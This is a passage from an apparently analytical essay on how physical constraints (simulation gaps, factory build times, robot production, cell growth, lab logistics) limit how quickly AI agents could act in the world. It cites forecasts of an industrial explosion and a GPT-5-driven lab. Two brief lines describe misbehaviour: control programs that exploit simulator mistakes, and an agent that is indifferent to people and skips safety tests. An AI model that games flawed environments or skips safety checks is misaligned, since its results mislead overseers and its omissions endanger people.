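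Prediction doesn't help when an experiment uses the physical product of the one before. A plant breeder can't cross the third generation until the second has grown and flowered. One fault can also hide another. If a rocket engine explodes at ignition, engineers can't learn how it behaves at full thrust, so they have to repair the first fault before they can look for the next. An agent that understood engines perfectly would avoid both faults, but it would first have to acquire that understanding.

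### Simulation in place of physical trials

Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI systems that learned to control robots, sometimes purely in simulation, as evidence that thinking can replace tests. Robotics is a good field for checking this claim because researchers can run the same control program in a simulator and on a real machine.

Simulation has worked very well for some tasks. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once. Even in a simulation that runs no faster than real time, 4,000 robots get 11 years of practice in a day. Control programs trained in simulation have guided four-legged robots across difficult ground and beaten human champions at drone racing. The simulator doesn't have to be exact, because developers randomly vary properties such as friction and weight during training. The program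 learns to cope with many slightly different worlds, and with luck the real world is similar enough to one of them.

Contact between objects is much harder to simulate. Real materials bend, friction changes with speed, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Aljalbout and colleagues add that simulators rarely include wear or a battery's falling voltage. They also say that some processes, such as turbulence, are so sensitive to starting conditions that even a perfect model couldn't reproduce them. Control programs can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) mentions simulated robots that took shortcuts through space they shouldn't have been able to cross.

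In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) measured how well a detailed simulator of a cheap robot arm predicts the real arm's performance at moving household objects around a table. Five control programs, none trained on data from the real set-up, ran both in the simulator and on a real arm. Their success rates ranked in the same order in both, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. But the simulator overestimated every program's success rate, by 9 to 31 percentage points. The top-ranked program succeeded in 29 of 45 real attempts. A developer could therefore use this simulator to choose the best program, but not to decide whether that program was good enough.

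The simulator also required a lot of work outside the computer. Hickok built it from a scan of the real room and photographs of about 60 real objects, and adjusted the simulated objects to match the originals. The programs learned from 3,629 demonstrations, totaling 18.5 hours, in which people steered the simulated arm.

Evidence from other simulators is mixed. Hickok cites MolmoB0T, a control program that learned without real demonstrations and succeeds at 79.2% of real pick-and-place tasks. But in another study Hickok cites, with 1,115 real trials, rankings from SIMPLER, a simulator that had done well in earlier tests, agreed only weakly with those from the real robot. World models, which are AI models that predict the results of a robot's actions, often predicted success for attempts that had failed.

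Small errors in a simulator matter more when an agent uses it for many rounds of improvement. According to *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026), even minor differences between simulation and reality can make it hard to find changes that improve both the simulated score and real performance. After a thousand simulated rounds, an agent might mostly have learned the simulator's mistakes. Simulators can also hide the time an agent spends thinking. Hickok notes that tests of AI agents commonly pause the simulated world while the agent works out its next move, but a ball rolling across a real table keeps moving during that time.

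Simulators of robot arms are also easy to check. An attempt in Hickok's benchmark lasts at most 75 seconds, so 45 attempts on a real arm need less than an hour of movement. A reliable simulator would save far more time when each physical trial takes months, as in many animal experiments, but researchers would also have far fewer chances to find its errors.

### Testing the finished product

Even if an agent gets a design right at the first attempt, users may want proof that it works. To be 95% sure that a device fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a tester needs about 3,000 uses without a failure. This may not take long, because the tester can run many copies at the same time. But running 1,000 pumps for a week shows very little about how a pump wears in its fifth year.

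Spacecraft need physical tests despite the thinking that goes into their design. In 2017, engineers tested the mirrors and instruments of the James Webb Space Telescope in a giant vacuum chamber for about 100 days. In 2018, a test that imitated the noise of a launch shook fasteners loose from the cover of the telescope's sunshield. Engineers had worked on the telescope for well over a decade by then without finding this fault.

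An agent can skip testing and accept the risk. This is reasonable when a failure has minor consequences, as with a batch of proteins that the agent can reorder two days later, but it is reckless for a bridge. An agent that didn't care about harming people could skip safety tests that responsible companies would have to run, so the time those companies need may overestimate how long the agent would take.

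### Digital work and existing equipment

An agent can also avoid waiting by choosing different work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a very fast mind would prefer to work with digital objects and could earn its living in the information economy. If it needed to act physically, it could use extremely small tools, which can move faster than large ones. Nobody has built general-purpose tools that small, but agents can already do digital work.

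An agent that needs money could write and sell software instead of building a factory. One that needs computing power could rent it instead of waiting for a new data centre. For physical tasks, it could use machines and people already in place, such as by sending a design to a machine shop or paying a laboratory to run a test. It could also design around what suppliers have in stock. In the circuit-board project, each round included ten days of making, shipping and testing. A suitable ready-made board that arrived the next day would eliminate most of that wait.

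But existing machine shops and laboratories are limited in number, so queues grow if thousands of agents send them work at the same time. They can also make only what their machines allow. And an agent that works for someone else often can't replace a physical goal with a software one, for example when a hospital needs a new wing.

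## The view that robots and automated factories remove the delay

An agent that sends its designs to existing machine shops and laboratories has to wait for free machines and for the people who run them. Robots could run those machines through the night and build more shops, laboratories and robots. Some researchers expect this to lead to an *industrial explosion*, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories and physical output grows faster and faster.

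Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how this might happen in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. They assume that AI can already do the mental work of top human experts, cheaply and in any quantity. Physical industry then speeds up in three stages: AI directs human workers, robots replace those workers, and finally much smaller machines replace the robots.

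### How Forethought estimates the three speeds

In the stage of AI-directed human labour, workers wear cameras and microphones, and AI advises each of them in real time. Forethought multiplies three factors to estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold. Better individual work would roughly double output, because studies find that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management would triple it, since top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI and take up manual work would double it again. The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to ten.

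The threefold gain from management looks optimistic. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates a much smaller gain in his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). In a typical US manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets roughly 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, a gain of well under 20%. Forethought compares the average firm with firms above the 90th percentile, but that explains only part of the difference. The tenfold estimate also requires enough machines and materials for all the extra workers.

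Forethought expects the number of robots in the world to double in about a year once robots can do all physical work. The most recent doubling took six years. One of Forethought's two estimates compares the value that factories add with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, US manufacturers added about $2.60 of value for every $5.40 of physical capital they used. If they had made only factories and machines, they would have needed about two years to match the value of their existing capital. Forethought shortens this to a year or less, mainly because it expects AI to run factories two to four times as productively.

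The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done per hour would do work worth $240,000 a year, enough to repay a price of $100,000 in five months. But doubling the number of robots every five months would require building new factories in weeks, which today takes one to two years. Forethought therefore raises the estimate to between one and two years, then halves it because AI would replace the paid mental work included in the robot's price.

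Both calculations are based on money, and a machine that pays for itself in six weeks can still take a year to deliver. Forethought's estimate of the initial doubling time also varies, from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix.

The doubling time then shrinks as manufacturers learn from experience. Based on how quickly costs fell in other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before robots become twice as easy to make. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings. After just under six years, there would be about 260,000 times as many robots, and they would be doubling in less than six days. If the doubling time halved only after every five doublings, reaching that speed would take about ten years.

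Forethought calls the final stage nanotechnology, meaning very small machines that can build a wide range of structures. In its podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill call it atomically precise manufacturing and discuss the case for weekly doubling. The estimate of days or weeks is based on how fast animal populations grow. Fruit fly populations can double in days, and rat populations in about six weeks.

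Forethought also checks whether robots would run out of energy before they became that fast. A twentieth of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids if each used as little energy as a human body. That is a billion times as many humanoids as companies had ever built. Extending the cost trends that far gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions, a few hours on middling assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so a cost trend extended a billionfold is weak evidence of what is physically possible.

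The comparison with animals is better evidence, but animals have an easier task. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed out that animals eat molecules other organisms have made, whereas a factory has to start from rock. Davidson replied that duckweed, a floating plant, makes its own food from sunlight and still doubles within days. The commenter answered that duckweed takes carbon from the air and minerals already dissolved in water, so it doesn't have to mine or smelt anything. Davidson also withdrew the note's description of days or weeks as an upper bound. He wrote that engineers might do better than evolution, but that a creature as simple as a fruit fly might not be able to rebuild a whole economy.

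### Binder's model of an economy that copies itself

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a much more detailed estimate. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans can do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that such an AI could also operate robots, because the most demanding remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. The hardware is largely available. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they lacked vision and intelligence. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks.

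Binder uses *input-output tables* to estimate how fast an economy of such robots could grow. These tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other. The US tables for 2017 cover 402 industries, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

An invented economy with only one product, machines, shows how the calculation works. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $100 of output a year. The economy uses up $40 of this as materials and $10 to replace worn-out machines. It adds the other $50 to its stock of machines, which therefore grows at a rate of 0.5 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years. With many industries, the same balance is

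*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. For each dollar of output, *A* gives the materials an industry uses up, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the equipment and buildings it needs. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible growth rate, *g*, when people consume nothing and all industries grow at the same rate.

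The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which includes the cost of robots and computing, estimates that the economy would double in 1.2 years if factories kept their present hours. It would double in about ten and a half months if they ran day and night with realistic pauses for maintenance. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the day-and-night figure would rise to 1.5 years.

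Construction delays slow growth less than one might expect. Even if buildings took an average of two years to become useful and equipment took six months, the day-and-night economy would double in about 1.5 years. The average delay is only about half the construction time, because builders use some of the materials near the end.

The model's economy grows so fast because it reinvests everything it produces. People today consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces things that have worn out. Building many more factories would be pointless without more workers, but an automated economy can manufacture its workers. Binder calculates that the automated economy would double every 20 months if half of its output went to people.

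Binder considers 2017 methods a conservative choice. An automated economy wouldn't need offices, and it could build lighter machines that wear out sooner, because a machine designed to last 30 years is wasteful when output doubles every year. It could also bring back older methods that used more labour and less equipment, such as those of 1947 steel mills. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that such changes would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. This figure is less certain, partly because the AI model Claude estimated, without measurements, how much lighter engineers could make each type of equipment at most.

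All these results assume full automation but don't show when, or whether, it will happen. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is.

### The slower start from today's economy

Machinery makes up about 1% of US output today but 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy, which doubles every year. Factories that make machine tools have to be built before those tools can equip other factories.

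The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this transition while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months. Energy production, which Binder considers the best single measure of the economy's size, takes much longer because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. Energy production doubles in 2.4 years if factories run day and night and new ones start work immediately, or in four to five years with more realistic savings rates and construction delays. The next doubling takes roughly half as long.

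Binder therefore expects it to take several years for total output to double after AGI arrives. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. An agent that ordered a machine tool during this boom might wait longer than it would today because of competing orders, even if robots later shortened the wait.

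### How quickly companies could build the robots

Denain and Rivière (2026) start from factories and parts, whereas Binder works from whole industries. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, they estimate that companies built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They don't trust this trend, because it starts from very few robots and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Companies also built about 570,000 robotic arms, but at the recent growth rate, production of arms takes eight years to double.

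Robot output can't rise far above its present trend until the first new factories open. With unlimited money, a factory in China could take six to nine months to build, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries it would take more than two years, but converting an existing US car plant could take only six to ten months.

The scarcest parts are high-precision *reducers*, gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slower, stronger movement of a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in the study needs six of them. If humanoids got the entire supply, that would be enough for 500,000 a year, about 30 times the 2025 output. Cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, impose the same limit. More dexterous robots would need more reducers. Tesla's latest design, for example, has about 50 actuators in each hand.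 But making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms or extreme precision of chipmaking, so Denain and Rivière think strong demand could raise output by 10 to 30 times by 2030.

Wars give some idea of how fast factories can respond to a sudden need. The table converts the study's growth figures into doubling times.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth during the surge | Doubling time during the surge |
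|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 times | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 times | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| First-person-view drones, Ukraine war | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |

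Production of some complex products doubled in well under a year with human workers and 1940s technology. Governments achieved this partly by ordering car factories to make military vehicles, and a robot company can't order other companies' factories to make robots. The rubber industry grew fastest, but it still took four years to build up from almost nothing.

Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027, and ask what yearly production rate companies could reach by the end of 2030. For humanoids, 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Extrapolating from wartime growth rates alone would have given 10 to 30 million. For four-legged robots, the study's central range is 8 to 15 million a year. For drones, 100 to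 200 million a year seems achievable, because manufacturers can expand production without large new factories.

Ten million humanoids running around the clock would work as many hours as about 40 million people on a 40-hour week. That would add little to the labor of the billions of people who do physical work, but it is plenty for particular projects. An agent that could pay for a few hundred robots wouldn't have to wait for the whole economy to change.

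These ranges assume that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière mostly leave out robots that build other robots, though they expect such robots to speed up production after the first few waves. The scenarios that Forethought and Binder describe could therefore exceed their figures. In Binder's model of the transition, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year, which he considers broadly comparable with the Epoch figures.

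### Replies about bottlenecks

Critics have suggested several obstacles that might keep the number of robots from doubling so quickly. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* pointed to mines, which take about 2.6 years to build and bring into production, even after more than a decade of exploration and planning. Davidson answered that a three-year construction time doesn't prevent the economy from doubling every year. If the number of robots doubles yearly, they can build eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the one before. This works if the robots start digging long before anyone needs the ore and if explorers have already found enough deposits.

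Binder adds that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large increases in its cost would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would make the economy's doubling time closer to two years than one.

Delays may be harder to remove in chipmaking. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* expected it to be the main bottleneck because it is very complex and has long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that building more capacity can make up for longer lead times. But he acknowledged that his tables might hide a chip shortage inside a larger industry. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, which discusses robots that build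 and run chip factories, also treats time lags as a reason not to expect extremely sudden change.

Another possibility is that robots can't do everything. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This could avoid a shortage of workers, as long as they can learn the task. But if the remaining task takes a person two weeks and every project needs it, no project can finish in less than two weeks.

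### An economy can double faster than it builds a factory

Davidson's answer about mines works because a doubling time describes throughput. It can be much shorter than the time needed to build any one thing. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder shows this with a one-product economy in which new output becomes useful capital only after a fixed delay. If *r* is the growth rate without the delay and *τ* is the delay in years, the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

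*g* = *r* · e^(−*gτ*).

The table applies this formula to an economy in which every new factory becomes useful one year after builders commit the materials.

| Growth rate without a delay, *r* | Doubling time without a delay | Doubling time with a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 a year | 10 months | 17 months |
| 8 a year | 1 month | 5.2 months |
| 80 a year | 3 days | 2.6 months |

In the last row, the economy doubles in 2.6 months even though every factory takes a year to build. Builders start more and more factories before the earlier ones are finished, so the number opening each month rises. A customer who needs one particular factory still waits a year in all three rows.

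The delay also limits how much faster the economy can grow with better machines. The machines in the last row are 100 times as productive as those in the first, but the economy grows less than seven times as fast. Much faster growth would require shortening the year-long delay.

### What more robots can shorten

Robots would have the greatest effect on queues. A power transformer takes about three months to make, according to the series, but buyers wait several years because of the orders ahead of theirs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* leaves such backlogs out of its delays, on the grounds that they don't reflect how long anything takes to build. If robots built enough transformer factories, most of the wait would disappear, but the three months would remain until somebody improved the production process.

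Robots would also save a lot of time by working around the clock. A workshop with one shift is open for 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so robots could finish a job that needs constant attention about four times as fast. Extra robots can prepare the next machine while the current one is running, or work on different parts of a building at once, until they get in each other's way.

Robots can't shorten a step whose pace depends on chemistry or biology. Binder's model includes minimum times he calls "physics floors", such as how long concrete takes to harden and living things take to grow. Even in the version with AGI, biological medicines made in cell cultures keep their present production cycle of 30 to 60 days. He assumes that AI would cut production cycles to a third of their present length for most factory goods, but by only 20% for farming. The factor of three is an assumption, so it doesn't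 show that any particular process could go that fast.

Suppose a company wants a batch of an antibody that cells take 45 days to produce. The order first waits 30 days for equipment. Preparation and purification take 120 hours of work, or three weeks with one shift a day. The whole job takes 96 days. With enough robots and equipment, there would be no queue and the 120 hours of work could run around the clock and finish in five days, so the batch would be ready in 50 days. Adding more robots could save at most another five days, because the cells would still need 45.

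To go below 45 days, the company would need a new method, such as cells that produce the antibody faster or a process that doesn't use cells. Solar power has a similar limit. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* noted that a solar panel takes one to four years to generate the energy used to make it, so a factory powered only by such panels couldn't copy itself any faster. Another commenter replied that this is a limit of current panels, not of physics. Panels that took much less energy to make would remove it, but more robots making today's panels would not.

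Smaller machines are another possible new method. An engineer commenting on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimated that a self-copying machine shop at a fifth of normal size could double in about five weeks, because most industrial processes run faster at smaller scale. The engineer listed ovens and electric motors among the exceptions. The small shop could later build full-sized machines, but nobody has built such a shop.

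Few people have worked out in detail what new methods could achieve. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineering studies of what large numbers of fast AIs could build. It cites Binder's design for a minimal solar power system as the only public example Epoch AI could think of.

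## Waiting times in biology and chemistry laboratories

Biologists record how long each step of a protocol takes, so a reader can separate the time that cells and chemicals need from the time that people and machines add. One very common protocol is to clone a gene and test its protein. A biologist copies the gene, inserts it into a *plasmid* (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own), lets bacteria multiply and produce the protein, then purifies the protein and measures how well it works.

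### Cloning a gene, hour by hour

The table gives typical times for doing this in the bacterium *E. coli*, once the DNA and chemicals have arrived. Handling means the pipetting, loading and measuring that a person or robot does.

| Step | Handling (hours) | Growth or reaction (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the gene | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Check and purify the copies | 1 | 0.5 |
| Join the gene to the plasmid | 0.5 | 1 |
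| Put the plasmid into bacteria | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Grow colonies on a plate | 0 | 16 |
| Grow one colony in broth | 0.5 | 14 |
| Extract the plasmid and read its sequence | 2 | 4 |
| Move the plasmid into a protein-producing strain and grow colonies | 0.5 | 17 |
| Grow a starter culture | 0.5 | 14 |
| Grow the main culture and make the protein | 1 | 7 |
| Break open the cells and purify the protein | 4 | 0.5 |
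| Test the protein | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 78 |

Without pauses, the protocol takes 90 hours, or just under four days. A biologist who starts on a Monday and works only weekdays would usually finish on Wednesday of the following week. Most of the growth happens overnight, but colonies ready at two in the morning sit until the biologist arrives, and the weekend adds more delay. Robots working day and night would save more than five days without speeding up any step. Instant handling would then save only 12 more hours. Bacterial growth accounts for almost 70 of the remaining 78 hours.

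Good planning can remove some of the time spent waiting for bacteria to grow. Biologists usually put a new plasmid first into a strain that copies DNA reliably and then into one that produces a lot of protein. Going straight to the protein-producing strain would save 17.5 hours, but fewer of the bacteria would take up the plasmid, so the attempt is more likely to fail. If the plasmid's sequence is wrong, it takes 40 hours to join the gene to the plasmid again and repeat every step up to the sequencing. Most biologists therefore grow several colonies at once, in the hope that at least one has the correct sequence.

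### How fast cells and animals grow

A visible colony of bacteria contains roughly ten million cells, and a single cell needs a little over 23 rounds of division to produce that many. The same work takes much longer with cells that divide more slowly.

| Cells | Time per division | Time from one cell to ten million |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a marine bacterium | 10 minutes | 4 hours |
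| *E. coli* | 20 minutes | 8 hours |
| Baker's yeast | 90 minutes | 35 hours |
| Human cells, common laboratory lines | 24 hours | 23 days |

These times are for good conditions. In practice, *E. coli* colonies take about 16 hours to grow, because the cells need time to adjust to the plate and their growth slows when they get crowded.

Starting with a thousand times as many cells saves ten divisions, which take over three hours for *E. coli* and ten days for human cells. But a biologist who edits a gene in human cells often has to grow the whole population from one edited cell, to be sure that every cell carries the same change. This growth takes weeks, and using more robots doesn't shorten it.

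Animal experiments take even longer. A mouse is pregnant for about three weeks, and her young need another six to eight weeks before they can breed, so each generation takes about ten weeks. Studies of tumours in mice often last one to three months. In standard safety tests, animals receive a drug for 28 days, 90 days or as long as nine months, and a test of whether the drug causes cancer in rats takes about two years.

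Researchers can shorten an experiment on lifespan by using an animal with a shorter life. The nematode worm *C. elegans* lives for about three weeks and a laboratory mouse for two to three years, so the experiment runs about 40 times as fast in worms. But worms have no lungs or blood vessels, and a treatment that helps them may do nothing for people. Researchers would probably still need a mouse study for the few treatments that work in worms.

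### Six rounds in six months

*Cell-free protein synthesis* avoids most of the bacterial growth in the cloning protocol. Instead of putting a gene into living bacteria, researchers mix its DNA with *lysate*, the contents of broken-open cells, and add nutrients and an energy source. In February 2026, the AI company OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an attempt to make this process cheaper.

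In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's language model GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots in Boston. Together they formed a *self-driving laboratory*, in which software chooses the experiments, robots carry them out and the results guide the next choice. GPT-5 looked for mixtures that produce a green fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram. The robots put the ingredients into plates with 384 small wells, kept the plates warm, and measured how brightly each well glowed. A plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

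| Round | Plates | Mixtures | What people changed during or after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Reformulated chemicals that the robots dispensed unevenly |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | Bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Switched plasmids, improved the lysate, gave GPT-5 more tools and data |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Retested the best mixtures in larger wells and in tubes |
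| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | Began to score GPT-5's reasoning against a checklist |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | – |

The cheapest mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best earlier recipe, and yielded 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 wasn't the only cause of the improvement. Before the fourth round, researchers gave it internet access, data-analysis software and the paper containing the earlier recipe, and the new plasmid and better lysate arrived at the same time. Performance jumped in that round, but too much had changed at once to tell how much each change contributed.

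Smith and colleagues count 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures over the six rounds, although their counts for each round add up to only 28,008 mixtures. Near the end of their paper, they give larger totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures, as does OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). Neither source explains the difference. The 100 extra plates would hold about 65 mixtures each, close to the average of 62 on the other 480, so the larger totals probably include similar plates that the researchers left out of the six-round count.

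The whole project took six months. (Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* gives two months, which was the length of the last three rounds.) The standard incubation lasted 20 hours, so six consecutive incubations would take five days, less than 3% of the project. According to Scientific American, GPT-5 needed about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments. An infinitely fast model would therefore have saved about six hours over the six rounds.

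Much of the remaining time went into making the experiment work. In the first round, the results from four copies of the same mixture had a typical spread of more than 40% of their average. Some chemicals were too concentrated for the robots to dispense accurately, and others formed solid particles. Ginkgo's staff changed the solutions and tested them by hand, which brought the typical spread down to 17%. They also had to order the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested and wait for them to arrive.

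Making the improved lysate still required growing cells. Staff grew a starter culture overnight, fermented a larger batch, washed the cells three times, froze them, broke them open and spun the result twice. Another company grew the bacteria that supplied the plasmid. A laboratory can freeze a large batch of lysate and use it for many experiments, so growing cells delays a round only when somebody wants to change the lysate.

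Limited equipment also makes a round take longer. When Ginkgo's laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours. Others spent only six hours in a shaking incubator, depending on which machine was free. The 20-hour incubation was therefore partly a choice. Large rounds also take a long time to prepare. If each plate needs ten minutes on the busiest machine, the 146 plates of the first round would occupy it for a full day, which is longer than the incubation.

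A similar project could probably go much faster now. The first three rounds took about four months and the last three about two, although the last three had nearly as many plates. If nothing went wrong and each round took two days, six rounds would take less than two weeks. But that assumes somebody has already found the faults in the chemicals and robots. An agent that understood chemistry better might have predicted which ingredients would form particles, which could have saved far more time than analysing the data faster.

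### What the reported speed-ups measure

In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications, then chose round numbers for two scenarios. In the first, with the AI of 2025, thinking and physical work both go twice as fast. In the second, with much more capable AI and robots, thinking goes 100 times as fast and physical work 25 times as fast.

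The figures for thinking mostly measure how long one job takes. PaperQA2, a system that reads scientific papers, wrote an encyclopaedia-style article in eight minutes, whereas human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. Many of the figures for physical work measure throughput instead. In one chemistry project, robots working on 16 samples at a time finished 688 experiments in eight days. Each experiment would take about half a day by hand, so Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate that the robots raised throughput about 40 times.

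The experiments themselves were hardly any faster. If the robots ran full batches one after another, they completed 43 batches in eight days. Each batch then took about four and a half hours, or roughly half a working day, which is about as long as a chemist takes. The gain came from running 16 experiments at once and working through the night. Hebenstreit and colleagues also acknowledge that robots gain mainly in these two ways. When each experiment depends on the result of the one before, only the night work would help.

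A protein-engineering project that they describe comes closer to measuring calendar time. With automated testing, it took six months, including shipping delays, compared with 6 to 12 months by conventional methods. The researchers thought that better planning could have cut this to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. They wanted their system to look good, but their estimates fit the Ginkgo project, where reactions also took up a small part of the total time.

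One company that runs laboratories for remote customers reports an even bigger gap. It says it generates publication-quality data 90 times as fast, in 24 hours instead of three months, but that the average time to publication falls only from about two years to one.

Hebenstreit and colleagues estimate the effect on a whole project using a version of the speed-up formula with a fixed part for biology. Their invented project lasts 36 months, with 24 months of thinking and 12 of physical work. Three of the physical months are taken up by growth and other biological processes that nothing can speed up. The table gives the project's length in months.

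| | Physical work as now | Twice as fast | 25 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking as now | 36.0 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Twice as fast | 24.0 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

In the fastest case, the project takes 3.6 months, which is ten times as fast as before. Three of those months are fixed biological time, so even if thinking and handling took no time, the project could never go more than 12 times as fast.

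The 12-fold ceiling depends entirely on Hebenstreit and colleagues' assumption that three months of the project are fixed. With six fixed months the ceiling would be sixfold, and with one month it would be 36-fold. The 25-fold speed-up of physical work is also too high for a project done in successive rounds, because much of the evidence for it comes from running experiments in parallel. If robots working day and night did the nine compressible months of work only three times as fast, the project would take 6.2 months and go about six times as fast.

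Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare the figures with projects they had led. Those projects had lasted six years on average, and thinking took up 73% of the time. All seven who rated experiment design thought a 100-fold gain was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same about generating hypotheses. Seven of the eight also thought a 25-fold gain was too high for carrying out experiments. Eight people are a very small sample. Their doubts about hypotheses and design also concern how well AI can think, which has changed a lot since 2025.

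Their reasons for doubting the physical figure are more useful. One researcher needed blood samples from 200 people, and another studied an effect that appeared three months after a treatment. More staff would speed up the blood sampling but not the three-month wait.

### Shortening a step by changing the method

Hebenstreit and colleagues treat biological time as fixed in their model because they deliberately consider only existing research methods. A new method can shorten the fixed part too. In an automated materials laboratory they mention, *sintering*, the heating of a powder until its grains fuse, took ten minutes instead of two to six hours, which is 12 to 36 times as fast. If a sample also needed two hours of preparation and measurement, replacing a four-hour sintering step with the new method would cut the total from six hours to two hours and ten minutes, making the whole process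 nearly three times as fast.

Cell-free synthesis can also shorten protein tests. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Scientific American that it removes the need to clone the DNA, put it into a cell and wait for the cell to grow. In the cloning protocol, copying and purifying the gene takes 3.5 hours and testing the protein takes two. If the copied DNA could go straight into the cell lysate, and mixing took half an hour and the reaction 20 hours, the result would be ready in 26 hours instead of 90. With a six-hour reaction, it would be ready in 12.

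The new method doesn't suit every protein. Smith and colleagues tried one of their best mixtures on 12 other proteins. Six reached levels high enough to see with a standard laboratory stain, and a more sensitive test detected nine. A researcher who needs one of the other three would have to improve the mixture, which takes more rounds, or go back to living cells. Yield also depended on the container. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams per litre in small tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, probably because less oxygen reached the liquid. A quick test in a plate can therefore be a poor guide to a mixture's yield at a larger scale.

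Changing the conditions of an existing method brings smaller gains and can damage the result. AutoDNA, a self-driving laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, uses an enzyme to build strands of DNA. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes how the laboratory's AI agents first raised the yield by changing the washing solution, adding a detergent and using more of the enzyme. When the agents then tried to shorten the reaction, the yield fell and they stopped. They had come close to the shortest time that still gave a good product with that enzyme under those conditions.

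### Automated laboratories in 2026

AutoDNA shows how long laboratory work can take even when robots do nearly all of the handling. Its longest demonstration converted digital data into DNA, stored the DNA, read it back and recovered the data. The 2025 version took 162.9 hours and 9,365 separate machine operations. The version published in *Nature* in November 2026 took 203.5 hours and 11,382 operations, according to 网易科技's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a Chinese news report. Both versions averaged about one operation a minute, over runs of about 7 and 8.5 days.

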